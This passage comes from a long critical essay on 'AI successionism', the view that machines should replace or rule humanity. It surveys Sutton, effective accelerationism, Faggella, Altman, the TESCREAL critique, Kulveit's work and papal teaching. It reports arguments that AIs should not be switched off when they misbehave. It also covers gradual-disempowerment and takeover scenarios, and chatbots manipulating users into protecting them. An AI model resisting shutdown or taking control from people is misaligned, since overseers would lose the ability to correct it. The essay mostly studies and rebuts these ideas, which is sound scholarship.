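The third premise looks weaker once we consider more than one planet. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the new creatures need neither air nor food, they could use the rest, and they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans.

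The fourth premise applies only if dying out would do little harm to the living. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thought many people would become discouraged and see little point in, say, cancer research that might take decades to produce results. If he is right, much of what people do now depends on confidence that others will come after them, and a planned extinction would do the living great harm even if nobody died early.

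In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher uses the same idea in favour of machines. He argues that the continuation of human-like lives after our own would help give our lives meaning, and that artificial beings could live those lives. This works only if our successors have something in common with us. A cancer researcher, for example, would get little comfort from successors who cannot get cancer. Danaher's argument gives people a reason to create artificial offspring, but no reason to stop having biological children.

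### Whether the machines would feel anything

Page's accusation and Shiller's first premise both assume that a mind's value does not depend on what it is made of. If a silicon creature can feel suffering and joy as a person can, it seems arbitrary to ignore those feelings because it is not made of carbon. Many opponents of replacement could accept this. But equal value is not a reason for anyone to make way. Two strangers may matter equally, and neither has to die for the other. To argue for replacement, Shiller also needs his claims about better lives and scarce resources.

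More importantly, nobody has shown that any AI system has experiences. Shiller assumes that people could build machines that do, and defends this only briefly, in a footnote. If artificial neurons can do the work of natural ones, he writes, people could build a creature that acts as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think it also feels as we do. This is reasonable for a creature whose inner workings resemble ours, but less convincing for a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings and would talk about them fluently whether or not it had any.

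The uncertainty matters because extinction is permanent. Suppose that a machine population would have ten times the well-being of the human one if the machines are conscious, and none if they are not, and that the chance of consciousness is 20 per cent. The average value of replacing humanity, counting the human population as 1, is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

Someone who goes by averages would therefore replace humanity and accept a four-in-five chance of a world in which nobody feels anything. But if scientists could settle the question first, people could step aside only if the answer was yes. The average would then be

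0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

So waiting is better unless the delay does great harm. Shiller could agree, since his thesis applies only once such creatures are possible. But he also calls it "very reasonable" to think that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. If that is true, waiting won't help, and replacing humans would always carry the risk that the machines have no minds.

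### Machines as children

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, in 2025. In 2023 he recorded a talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai. He told people to prepare for the succession but not to fear it, and asked why anyone would want greater beings to stay subservient.

Sutton later explained his view to the writer David A. Price, whose *Wall Street Journal* essay is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

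Moravec had made this comparison with his "mind children". Parents accept that their children will outlive them and inherit the world, so if machines are our children too, it seems that we should accept the same from them. But parents do not accept being killed by their children. They also have many ways to control a child without a button, such as locking up the medicines or, if a grown son attacks them, having the police take him away.

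The old always hand over the world to the young without being asked for their consent, and a defender of machine succession could cite this as a precedent. But the young are the children of the whole population. If a company built machine successors, a few thousand employees and investors would be choosing for eight billion people, most of whom might prefer that their own children inherit the world.

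The comparison works better as an argument about how people should treat machines that can feel. If such machines existed, switching one off for disobedience might well be cruel. That gives engineers a reason to be careful about creating them, but it is no reason to let them take over.

### The appeal to physics

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also placed AI in a history of the universe in which dust gave way to stars, stars to planets and planets to life. He described designed minds as the next stage and said people should be proud to bring it about. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) makes a similar claim in terms of thermodynamics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, started the movement in 2022 and wants people to develop AI as fast as possible. He calls e/acc a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards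 more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox.

Verdon draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who tried to explain the origin of life using a result about heat. For a small system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, the result compares a path that the system can take with the exact reverse of that path:

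probability of the path ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(*Q*/*kT*).

Here *Q* is the heat the system releases, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If a change releases heat equal to 10*kT*, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its exact reversal. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very unlikely to reverse. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy may, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing it, as living things are. Verdon extends this to civilisations, and expects those that capture and use the most energy to prevail.

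The equation does not support such a large claim. It compares a change with its reversal, and does not predict which of two different futures will happen. It also has no term for intelligence. Releasing heat quickly does not make something the goal of evolution, since a forest fire releases heat much faster than a thinking scientist does.

Even if physics did favour intelligent machines, it would not follow that people should help bring them about. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Physics also favours the decay of bridges, for example, but engineers still repaint them to slow it. To reach his conclusion, Verdon, like Kurzweil, must also judge that a more intelligent universe is a better one.

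Some defenders say that value lies in complexity. Opponents have pointed out that this gives absurd results under the usual definitions of complexity. One standard measure is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because English contains patterns that shorten the program.

### A worthy successor

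Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to give way only to a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity as a torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that they cannot imagine.

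Comparing people to torches implies that they matter because of the experiences they carry, as a torch matters because of its flame. In 1983 the philosopher Tom Regan objected to a similar assumption among utilitarians, saying they treated individuals like cups, which have no value apart from what someone pours into them. If people matter in their own right, replacing them with happier beings loses something, however much happiness results. A torch can also light another without going out, so if machines could carry consciousness to other galaxies, that would be a reason to send them, but not for anyone on Earth to disappear.

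Faggella thinks a successor should have more "potentia", his word for roughly the whole range of powers by which living things survive and develop. Critics suspect that potentia fails in the same way as "complexity" once someone tries to maximise it. Sympathetic readers reply that he never meant it as a single quantity to increase without limit. They read him as asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that the answer must be AI. This reading makes his view easier to accept, but it leaves much less clear what he wants people to do.

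His standard is also a reason not to rush, because most machines that could defeat humanity might feel nothing and value nothing worthwhile. Someone who wants only a worthy successor should therefore oppose building any superintelligence that nobody has shown to be worthy, and might support many of the same restrictions as someone who wants no successor at all.

### Sam Altman's merger

Before machine succession became a movement, Altman had proposed joining the machines instead. He told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that "a merge is our best scenario", according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. In a blog post the following year, he argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so everyone should be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader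 is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

As Altman described it, the merger could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it. In 2018 he signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised after his death.

Truthdig argues that Altman's best case amounts to human extinction, since people could join the machines' species only by becoming digital themselves. This treats the most extreme item on his list as what he means by all of them. It also assumes that someone who uploads does not survive as a human being, a question on which Moravec and his critics disagreed. But the milder versions of the merger would not put people and machines on one team, as he wants it to do. A person can become friends with a chatbot without gaining a stake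 in its success.

The premise about conflict is also doubtful, because humans have belonged to one species throughout recorded history and have fought one another for most of it. A merger might produce several enhanced groups with more powerful weapons, and people who refused to join would be powerless against all of them.

In November 2026 Altman defended human control. He said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and their voice in the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This is compatible with his earlier view if he thinks enhanced people would still make the decisions.

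### Whether it will happen anyway

Many defenders of machine succession also say that nobody can prevent it. Sutton gave Patel four reasons: no single body speaks for humanity or can make everyone act together, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concluded that either AI or people augmented by AI would take over.

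Sutton's first reason, like Vinge's argument from competition, is weaker if only the few who can build such machines need to agree. In 2025 only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, and only a handful of firms could afford to train the largest models. An agreement among them might still fail, especially as computing gets cheaper, but Sutton would have to show that it is bound to fail.

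His fourth reason assumes that power follows from intelligence, but among people it often doesn't. Countries don't choose their leaders by IQ test, and most have courts and elections partly to stop capable people from taking control. A machine far cleverer than everyone might get around such safeguards, so the human record is only limited comfort, but it does undermine the idea that more intelligent beings are entitled to rule. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point by comparing rule by AI with autocracy. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

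A better argument for inevitability concerns incentives. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations that bet on the machine future have done best, and they end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goal. thezvi is even more pessimistic. He thinks every plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent machines is unstable or worse than a handover, and that the only real alternative is not to build them. He claims that people would lose control once the machines existed, not that someone has to build them, so his forecast can be a reason to stop.

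If succession were certain, calling for it would be pointless. The prediction is useful only to someone who accepts that people can still affect how succession happens. It could then be a reason to prefer a kind successor to a cruel one, but that is an argument for making the best of a bad situation.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

These replies don't answer the charge of speciesism. The philosopher Bernard Williams addressed it directly in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Humans matter to humans, and our idea of what matters has to start from some point of view. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. A racist asked to justify himself usually invents some other reason, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, because "he isn't white" does not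 sound like a reason even to him. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and it sounds like one.

Williams then imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who arrive, study us and conclude that the universe would be better without us. A person who agreed with their reasoning might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought the right response was to ask, "Which side are you on?"

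Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the term speciesism, replied that people have asked the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to stop others from thinking about whether their own side was right. The objection is serious, because loyalty has excused many crimes. But a racist's loyalty harms people who already exist, while refusing to build a successor harms nobody unless we owe something to machines that will never exist. Williams' answer is therefore much stronger as a reason not to create our replacements than it would be as an excuse for mistreating conscious machines that already existed.

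The AI researcher Nina Panickssery also argues that people may prefer their own kind without apology. Other critics have called this a healthy territoriality, and argue that people may protect themselves and their descendants even if someone proves that another arrangement would be "more optimal". A reader objected that this argument defeats itself, because if everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, so may the founders of AI companies and the machines. But people can be free to have a goal without being free to pursue it however much it harms others. For example, a man may want his neighbour's house for no particular reason, but he may not evict her to get it.

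Another reader rejected the idea that future humans are "us", and felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time. This is a difference in values, and it is hard to see what argument could settle it. It matters less for the nearer future, because if machines replaced people within a century, those who lost out would include many people alive today and their grandchildren.

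Opponents of succession have also compared it to replacing a forest with plastic plants. Whatever someone says they like about the forest, the enthusiast promises a plastic version with more of it, and something is lost each time. Readers called this a caricature, because plastic trees are obviously worse. One described a better forest, with enormous trees, plenty of wildlife, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes. By analogy, people might one day know an AI so kind and thoughtful that they would rather have it as a descendant than a child of their own.

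The complaint is fair, since nobody has to believe that humans are the best possible beings. But the improved forest, with its handholds for climbers, walkways between the trees and wolves that never attack visitors, is better for the people who walk in it. A future without people would have to be better for somebody else, which again raises the question of whether the machines would be beings for whom things could be better or worse.

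### How many AI builders agree

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI laboratory staff whether machines should replace humanity. The available evidence is anecdotes, guesses and claims by competitors, and much of it concerns whether people should hand control to AI, which is a different question. Someone could favour a handover because she thinks a wise machine would look after humans better than they look after themselves.

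The best evidence of support for replacement itself is the New York symposium. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox concludes that this "is not a fringe view". A researcher from a major AI company told its reporter over drinks that it would be acceptable if humans did not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on. Few people would call the preservation of human writing survival. He was also just one man at an event that attracts people with such views, and attendance does not show agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which, if true, means that their view is rare.

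Headlines have made the evidence sound stronger than it is. Landymore's article on Price's essay is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but its text says only that some of these people are "pretty okay" with humanity being replaced or wiped out. Famous people's support for e/acc is also weak evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his profile. They may like the call for speed and care little about Verdon's views on biology.

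There is more evidence about support for handing over control, but it is not much better. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome", he said, though he liked it better than everybody dying. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, wrote that many people there saw such an outcome as one of the better ones. She has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that the share is higher inside the companies, according to Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Her estimate is an observer's guess. People online have guessed, with no better basis, that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers would accept being supplanted.

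In November 2026 the question became a public dispute between rival companies. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that a consensus had formed "among some employees" of Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were anonymous, and "some employees" could mean a dozen people or most of the company. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that the idea was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. Ball may be right, but he has a motive to say this because he works for Anthropic's main competitor.

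Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". Jan Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also rejected a handover. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed some of his earlier remarks, including one from February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions. Mills also reported that an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei answered that letting AI drive a car or design a drug is different from letting it govern. The distinction is sound, and he had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Connor Williams still thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. thezvi,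 who is critical of the company's plans, thinks the denial matches what Amodei has always said publicly.

The journalist Jasmine Sun argued in an interview recorded in June 2026, and summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that the share of believers may matter less than where they work. So few people can build the most advanced AI, she said, that their personal beliefs could affect decisions for a whole civilisation. She also found it troubling that prominent figures could not even agree that humans should stay in control.

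## Successionism named and opposed, 2023 to 2026

Page and Musk quarrelled among friends about machine successors, but by late 2026 a pope, several members of Congress and the head of AI at Meta had publicly opposed letting machines take over. These opponents disagree about where the idea came from and what it threatens, and some consider one another supporters of it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres were among the earliest critics to trace the view's intellectual origins. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which Torres spelled out in a 2023 Salon article as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

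Singularitarians want to bring about a Singularity that goes well. Cosmism here mainly means the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's recent version, not Fedorov's plan to raise the dead. The rationalists are an online community, much of it inspired by Yudkowsky, that studies how to think more clearly. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Longtermists give the far future great weight in such decisions because so many people could live in it.

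In the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres traced the vision behind these movements to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that relies on technology, and argue that companies pursue artificial general intelligence largely because of this eugenic tradition. Huxley, a eugenicist who spread the word "transhumanism", connects the two waves.

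The movements do overlap, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson were all involved with the Extropians. But an idea isn't wrong just because it has bad origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which their critics also use. The history matters only if the old contempt for supposedly inferior people survives. Torres has drawn attention to a racist e-mail that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. That is evidence about Bostrom, but it is little evidence about the thousands of people who later joined the effective altruists.

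Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built to read X-rays by giving it X-rays. Nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine meant to do everything, or show that it is safe. Employers can't test people for every situation either, but a machine can be copied a million times, and each copy would repeat its mistakes.

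Critics such as the writer Ozy Brennan, in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024, have objected that the acronym lumps together people who oppose each other. Verdon chose the name "effective accelerationism" as a dig at effective altruism. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas. Many AI safety researchers expect superintelligence as firmly as Kurzweil does but want to prevent or delay it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demanded a worldwide halt. In October 2025 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

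A label can still be useful if it picks out a belief that enemies share, as "Christian" does for both sides in the Thirty Years' War, but it doesn't predict who will try to build the machine and who will try to stop it. Torres has since loosened the definition, writing in October 2026 that TESCREAL is a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and that anyone who accepts it is a "TESCREAList". This makes the term easier to apply, but it may now cover an engineer who has absorbed the outlook of his workplace and has no connection with eugenics.

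### Transformed people or separate machines

By 2026 some writers were using the narrower term "AI successionism". Sigal Samuel used it in a May 2026 Vox article that reported on Faggella's symposium. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a wider wish to replace humanity. Successionists in the strict sense, such as Sutton, would let separate machines displace humans, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

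Torres describes a two-step plan in which people create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Someone who wants only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence would fail because ordinary humans would contribute nothing to a world run by posthumans and would use resources the posthumans wanted.

Some of the enthusiasts' own views support that prediction. Bernal thought his improved beings might have to reduce the numbers of the rest, and Moravec expected robot companies to price humans out of food and land. But Torres uses the prediction to label people who have never asked for extinction "pro-extinctionists". Amodei, for example, wrote that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and added that they carried risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly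 that the human species should die out. If Amodei is wrong to think that unenhanced people would be safe, his mistake is dangerous, but it does not mean that he wants them to die out.

"Extinction" also covers two different events. A species can end because its members die without children, or because their descendants gradually change into something else. If every family chose small improvements for a thousand years, biologists might decide that *Homo sapiens* no longer existed, although nobody had lost a child. A person could be horrified by the first kind of extinction and untroubled by the second.

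Uploading is the hardest case to classify. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* argues that a self is not something anyone can duplicate, so nobody could upload himself. If that is right, and Moravec and Parfit were wrong about what matters in survival, Torres's two routes would have the same outcome.

Torres also puts Yudkowsky on the list, quoting his remark wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways". Torres takes this to mean that there could be ethical reasons not to keep biological humans. Whatever Yudkowsky hopes for in the distant future, he is now campaigning to stop the machines from being built. Gebru and Torres also want researchers to stop trying to build general intelligence, so their position on the most urgent practical question is similar to his.

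### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, asks why anyone would find succession attractive. He treats ideas as memes, Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread from mind to mind and change on the way. A meme can spread because it is true or useful, and also because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

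Kulveit thinks AI produces a lot of this discomfort. Most people who build it know the argument that it could end in disaster, and they also want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is so dreadful that people look for reasons to stop thinking about it. Nobody wants to be on the losing side of history. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technical progress usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings.

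To remove all this discomfort, AI developers would need a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining old ideas until some combination removes the discomfort. Most developers settle for a milder belief, such as that it is better for careful people to build the machine first. Successionism is a rarer solution, and Kulveit sorts the ideas that make it up into four groups.

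Some ideas make the loss of humanity seem smaller, such as the thought that we are cruel apes who deserve what is coming. Others raise the standing of the machines, such as the claim that AIs are our children and the charge of speciesism, which borrows the prestige of the fight against racism. A third group makes the outcome seem inevitable. Kulveit quotes three technologists, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. The last group celebrates strength and speed. Kulveit's example is Andreessen's manifesto, which paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto.

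Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread these ideas too. A chatbot character that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user may persuade the user to protect it and recruit others. Companies counter this by training their models to seem harmless and content. He thinks the overall effect is unclear but expects chatbots to help spread ideas about AI consciousness and rights.

His theory predicts that the pressure grows as AGI approaches and is greatest among people with friends in the laboratories. Reports from San Francisco seem to fit this prediction, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who already hope for posthuman successors are more likely to seek jobs in AI. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking new employees about their views when they arrive and again a few years later, but nobody seems to have done this.

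One reader complained that Kulveit was psychoanalysing his opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. It can also be flattering to believe that the world is in danger and that you are among the few who understand why. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of "doom" and had notes for an essay on it. Another reader doubted that successionists feel the dread at all. Perhaps they assume that progress is good and never feel sad. In that case they would have no discomfort to relieve, and Kulveit's theory would explain only some successionists.

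Kulveit calls successionism false and dangerous, and gives his reasons in an appendix. One is that its defenders often argue for the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good. A reader commenting on *Alignment and Succession* thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of successionism now. Kulveit could agree, since he would let a much wiser humanity reconsider it later. Some of his readers thought even this conceded too much, because they suspected that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing, however wise humanity became.

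### What the opponents want to protect

Pope Leo XIV addressed transhumanism and posthumanism in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, which is a letter that sets out Catholic teaching. Church documents of 2025 and early 2026 had already criticised transhumanism, as the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) notes, but an encyclical carries more weight. Leo XIV compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago, whose islands are separate but share the same sea. They have in common a trust in technology and a wish to go beyond the limits of the human condition. He accepts that much of this is speculation, but thinks it affects political and economic choices by changing what people imagine.

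Leo objects to treating the human being as something to perfect or surpass, not to technology as such. People who think this way will more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy, and may then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weak. Gebru and Torres share this fear, and the eugenicists who sterilised disabled people show that it can happen. But it doesn't have to happen. Disabled people gained many of their legal rights in the same century that produced antibiotics and hip replacements.

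He also defends human limits, arguing that people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them", because illness, loss and failure can open them to compassion and to God. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, named transhumanism as the target. He was grateful for new medical technology but said that transhumanism makes overcoming every limit its highest ideal (Fernandez 2026).

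A transhumanist could answer that people find meaning in hardship because they have to, and that nobody would give a child smallpox to teach her brother compassion. Leo wouldn't either, since he welcomes technology that relieves suffering as long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love. But that condition rules out less technology than the rest of the chapter suggests. A woman who lives to 200 with an excellent memory could still love her friends, and she would grieve for more of them over her lifetime.

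Leo clearly opposes succession. He writes that humanity, "in all its grandeur and woundedness", must never be "replaced or surpassed". Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, so he presumably means that nothing should take humanity's place. Elsewhere he wants to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Someone with no religious belief can accept this point, which directly counters Sutton's argument about intelligence and power.

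Leo's alternative does depend on faith. He argues that people can become "more than human", but only through God's grace, and he warns against "a purely technical form of 'salvation'". He therefore agrees with the critics who see the Singularity as a rival to religion. Unlike most of them, he thinks the longing behind it is sound but that engineers are offering the wrong way to satisfy it.

Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor want to defend humanity without assuming that it was ever fixed. The subtitle of Samuel's article calls for "a new humanism" to be ready before the successionists win. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor borrows from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that human beings have to make themselves. Unlike wolves, people choose how to live and can choose again. Writing, cities and glasses have changed human life, so history counts against a defence that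 requires humanity to stay as it is now.

Transhumanists could use this to ask why people should stop remaking themselves now, and Vallor and Samuel can accept a good deal of human enhancement while opposing a handover. If the capacity to choose and revise is what matters, replacement would end it, and so would a machine that made all the important choices for us. A hearing implant clearly preserves that capacity, and an upload might, depending on whether the person survives. This view also explains what could be wrong with a comfortable life under a benevolent machine, which is harder to explain in terms of happiness alone.

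### Who gains from inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building AI. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives warn that a godlike machine is coming and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". They usually predict that the machine will arrive in five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to delay accountability. In his account, the forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, because investors supply the money and young researchers follow it, leaving other kinds of AI short of funding and people.

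Meanwhile, he argues, the public forgets the people whom existing systems harm. He describes warehouse workers who take orders from a handheld device, and moderators in poor countries who watch scenes of abuse so that software can learn to filter them. He would give workers a say in the software that manages them and let citizens' assemblies decide whether a city should use facial recognition.

O'Sullivan is right that the moving date is suspicious, and Armstrong and Sotala's study of old forecasts found a similar pattern. But a forecast can be true even if the forecaster profits from it. An oil company has an interest in predicting rising demand for oil, and we check its prediction by looking at demand. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and he doesn't obviously profit from his warnings.

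The warnings have also led to demands that no AI company would choose. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. Its sponsors take the forecast seriously but reject the claim of inevitability. O'Sullivan's charge is therefore much stronger against the claim of inevitability than against talk of superintelligence in general.

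He also overstates how much governments focus on the distant danger. One of his examples is an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, more than ten months before the essay came out.

### A handover nobody chose

O'Sullivan blames people who gain from the story. Kulveit and five colleagues had described a danger for which nobody need be to blame. In January 2025 they published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gives a fuller account of the displacement that Butler and Joy had worried about. Their argument runs roughly like this:

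1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
2. Machines become cheaper and better substitutes in all these roles.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to use the machines, since those that hold back fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to give them what they want. A strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers.
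5. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in the others. A company without workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and on media that make the new arrangement seem normal.
6. In the end people can't win back their influence, and might not even be able to secure what they need to live.

This argument does not depend on machines wanting power or deceiving anyone, or on AI improving suddenly. Making each system obey its owner would therefore not be enough.

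The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because people might keep their influence through laws and votes after they stopped being useful. Oil states offer some evidence. Political scientists have long argued that a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with its citizens than one funded by taxes, and many oil-rich countries are dictatorships. Rich democracies now raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on people's work, so automation could push them in the same direction. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, at least if they are in place first. However, the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and the machines in the argument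 would do those jobs too.

Another reply is that obedient machines would warn their owners in time. A manager who was warned would still face competition from firms that automate, but the warning could help people see that they need a common rule and work out terms their rivals might accept.

The conclusion about permanence is the most speculative part. People have lost political power before and regained it, though usually because their rulers needed their labour or feared their numbers.

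### Resignation among the builders

Some of the people building AI seem to have already accepted that humans will give way to machines. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (November 2023) described "doomer accelerationism", the attitude of people who fear what AI will do but help to develop it anyway. Sometimes they think the work will show them how to control it, and at other times they admit that it won't but can't think of anything else to do. The article attributed this attitude to a crisis in humanism, arguing that people who base their whole philosophy on human ability have little to fall back on once they expect machines to be better at everything.

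Three years later Teslo found a similar mood in San Francisco. The laboratory employee who told her that a benevolent AI would probably rule everyone also said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. She constantly heard people discuss the probability of human extinction, which many put at 10 per cent or more. To people who think extinction is that likely, survival under a benevolent AI can look like a good result.

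A few writers go further. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that making a successor might fulfil our purpose. Teslo thinks even Musk, who once argued against Page, has made peace with the idea. He has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". But she stresses that outright successionism does not seem common, and that most people she meets want humanity to survive.

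Teslo is more troubled by people who want humanity to survive but would let AI direct its future. Her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who described several versions of a handover in an essay. As she reads him, he prefers the version he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shares their values and then tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how anyone could establish that the machine was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

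Her first question is harder to answer than it looks, because a very persuasive machine could lead people to "satisfy themselves" whether or not it deserved their trust. Kulveit points out that a 2024 chatbot, GPT-4o, already persuaded some users to become emotionally dependent on it and to campaign for AI rights. A reversible handover would be less risky, since people could correct a mistake. A machine that shared their values would presumably give power back when they asked, so people who trust it lose little by keeping the right to ask. If they give up that right, their only protection is their first judgement, made when they knew least about how the machine would govern.

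Teslo insists that the resignation she heard is sincere and not "marketing hype", which seems to contradict O'Sullivan. Both could be right, because an engineer may honestly believe that nobody can stop superintelligence while his employer finds that belief convenient. The belief also relieves the engineer of responsibility, as Kulveit would predict. But his job gives him no special knowledge of whether governments could agree to stop superintelligence, so his despair is much weaker evidence about that than about how fast his models are improving.

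### Wang breaks with the script

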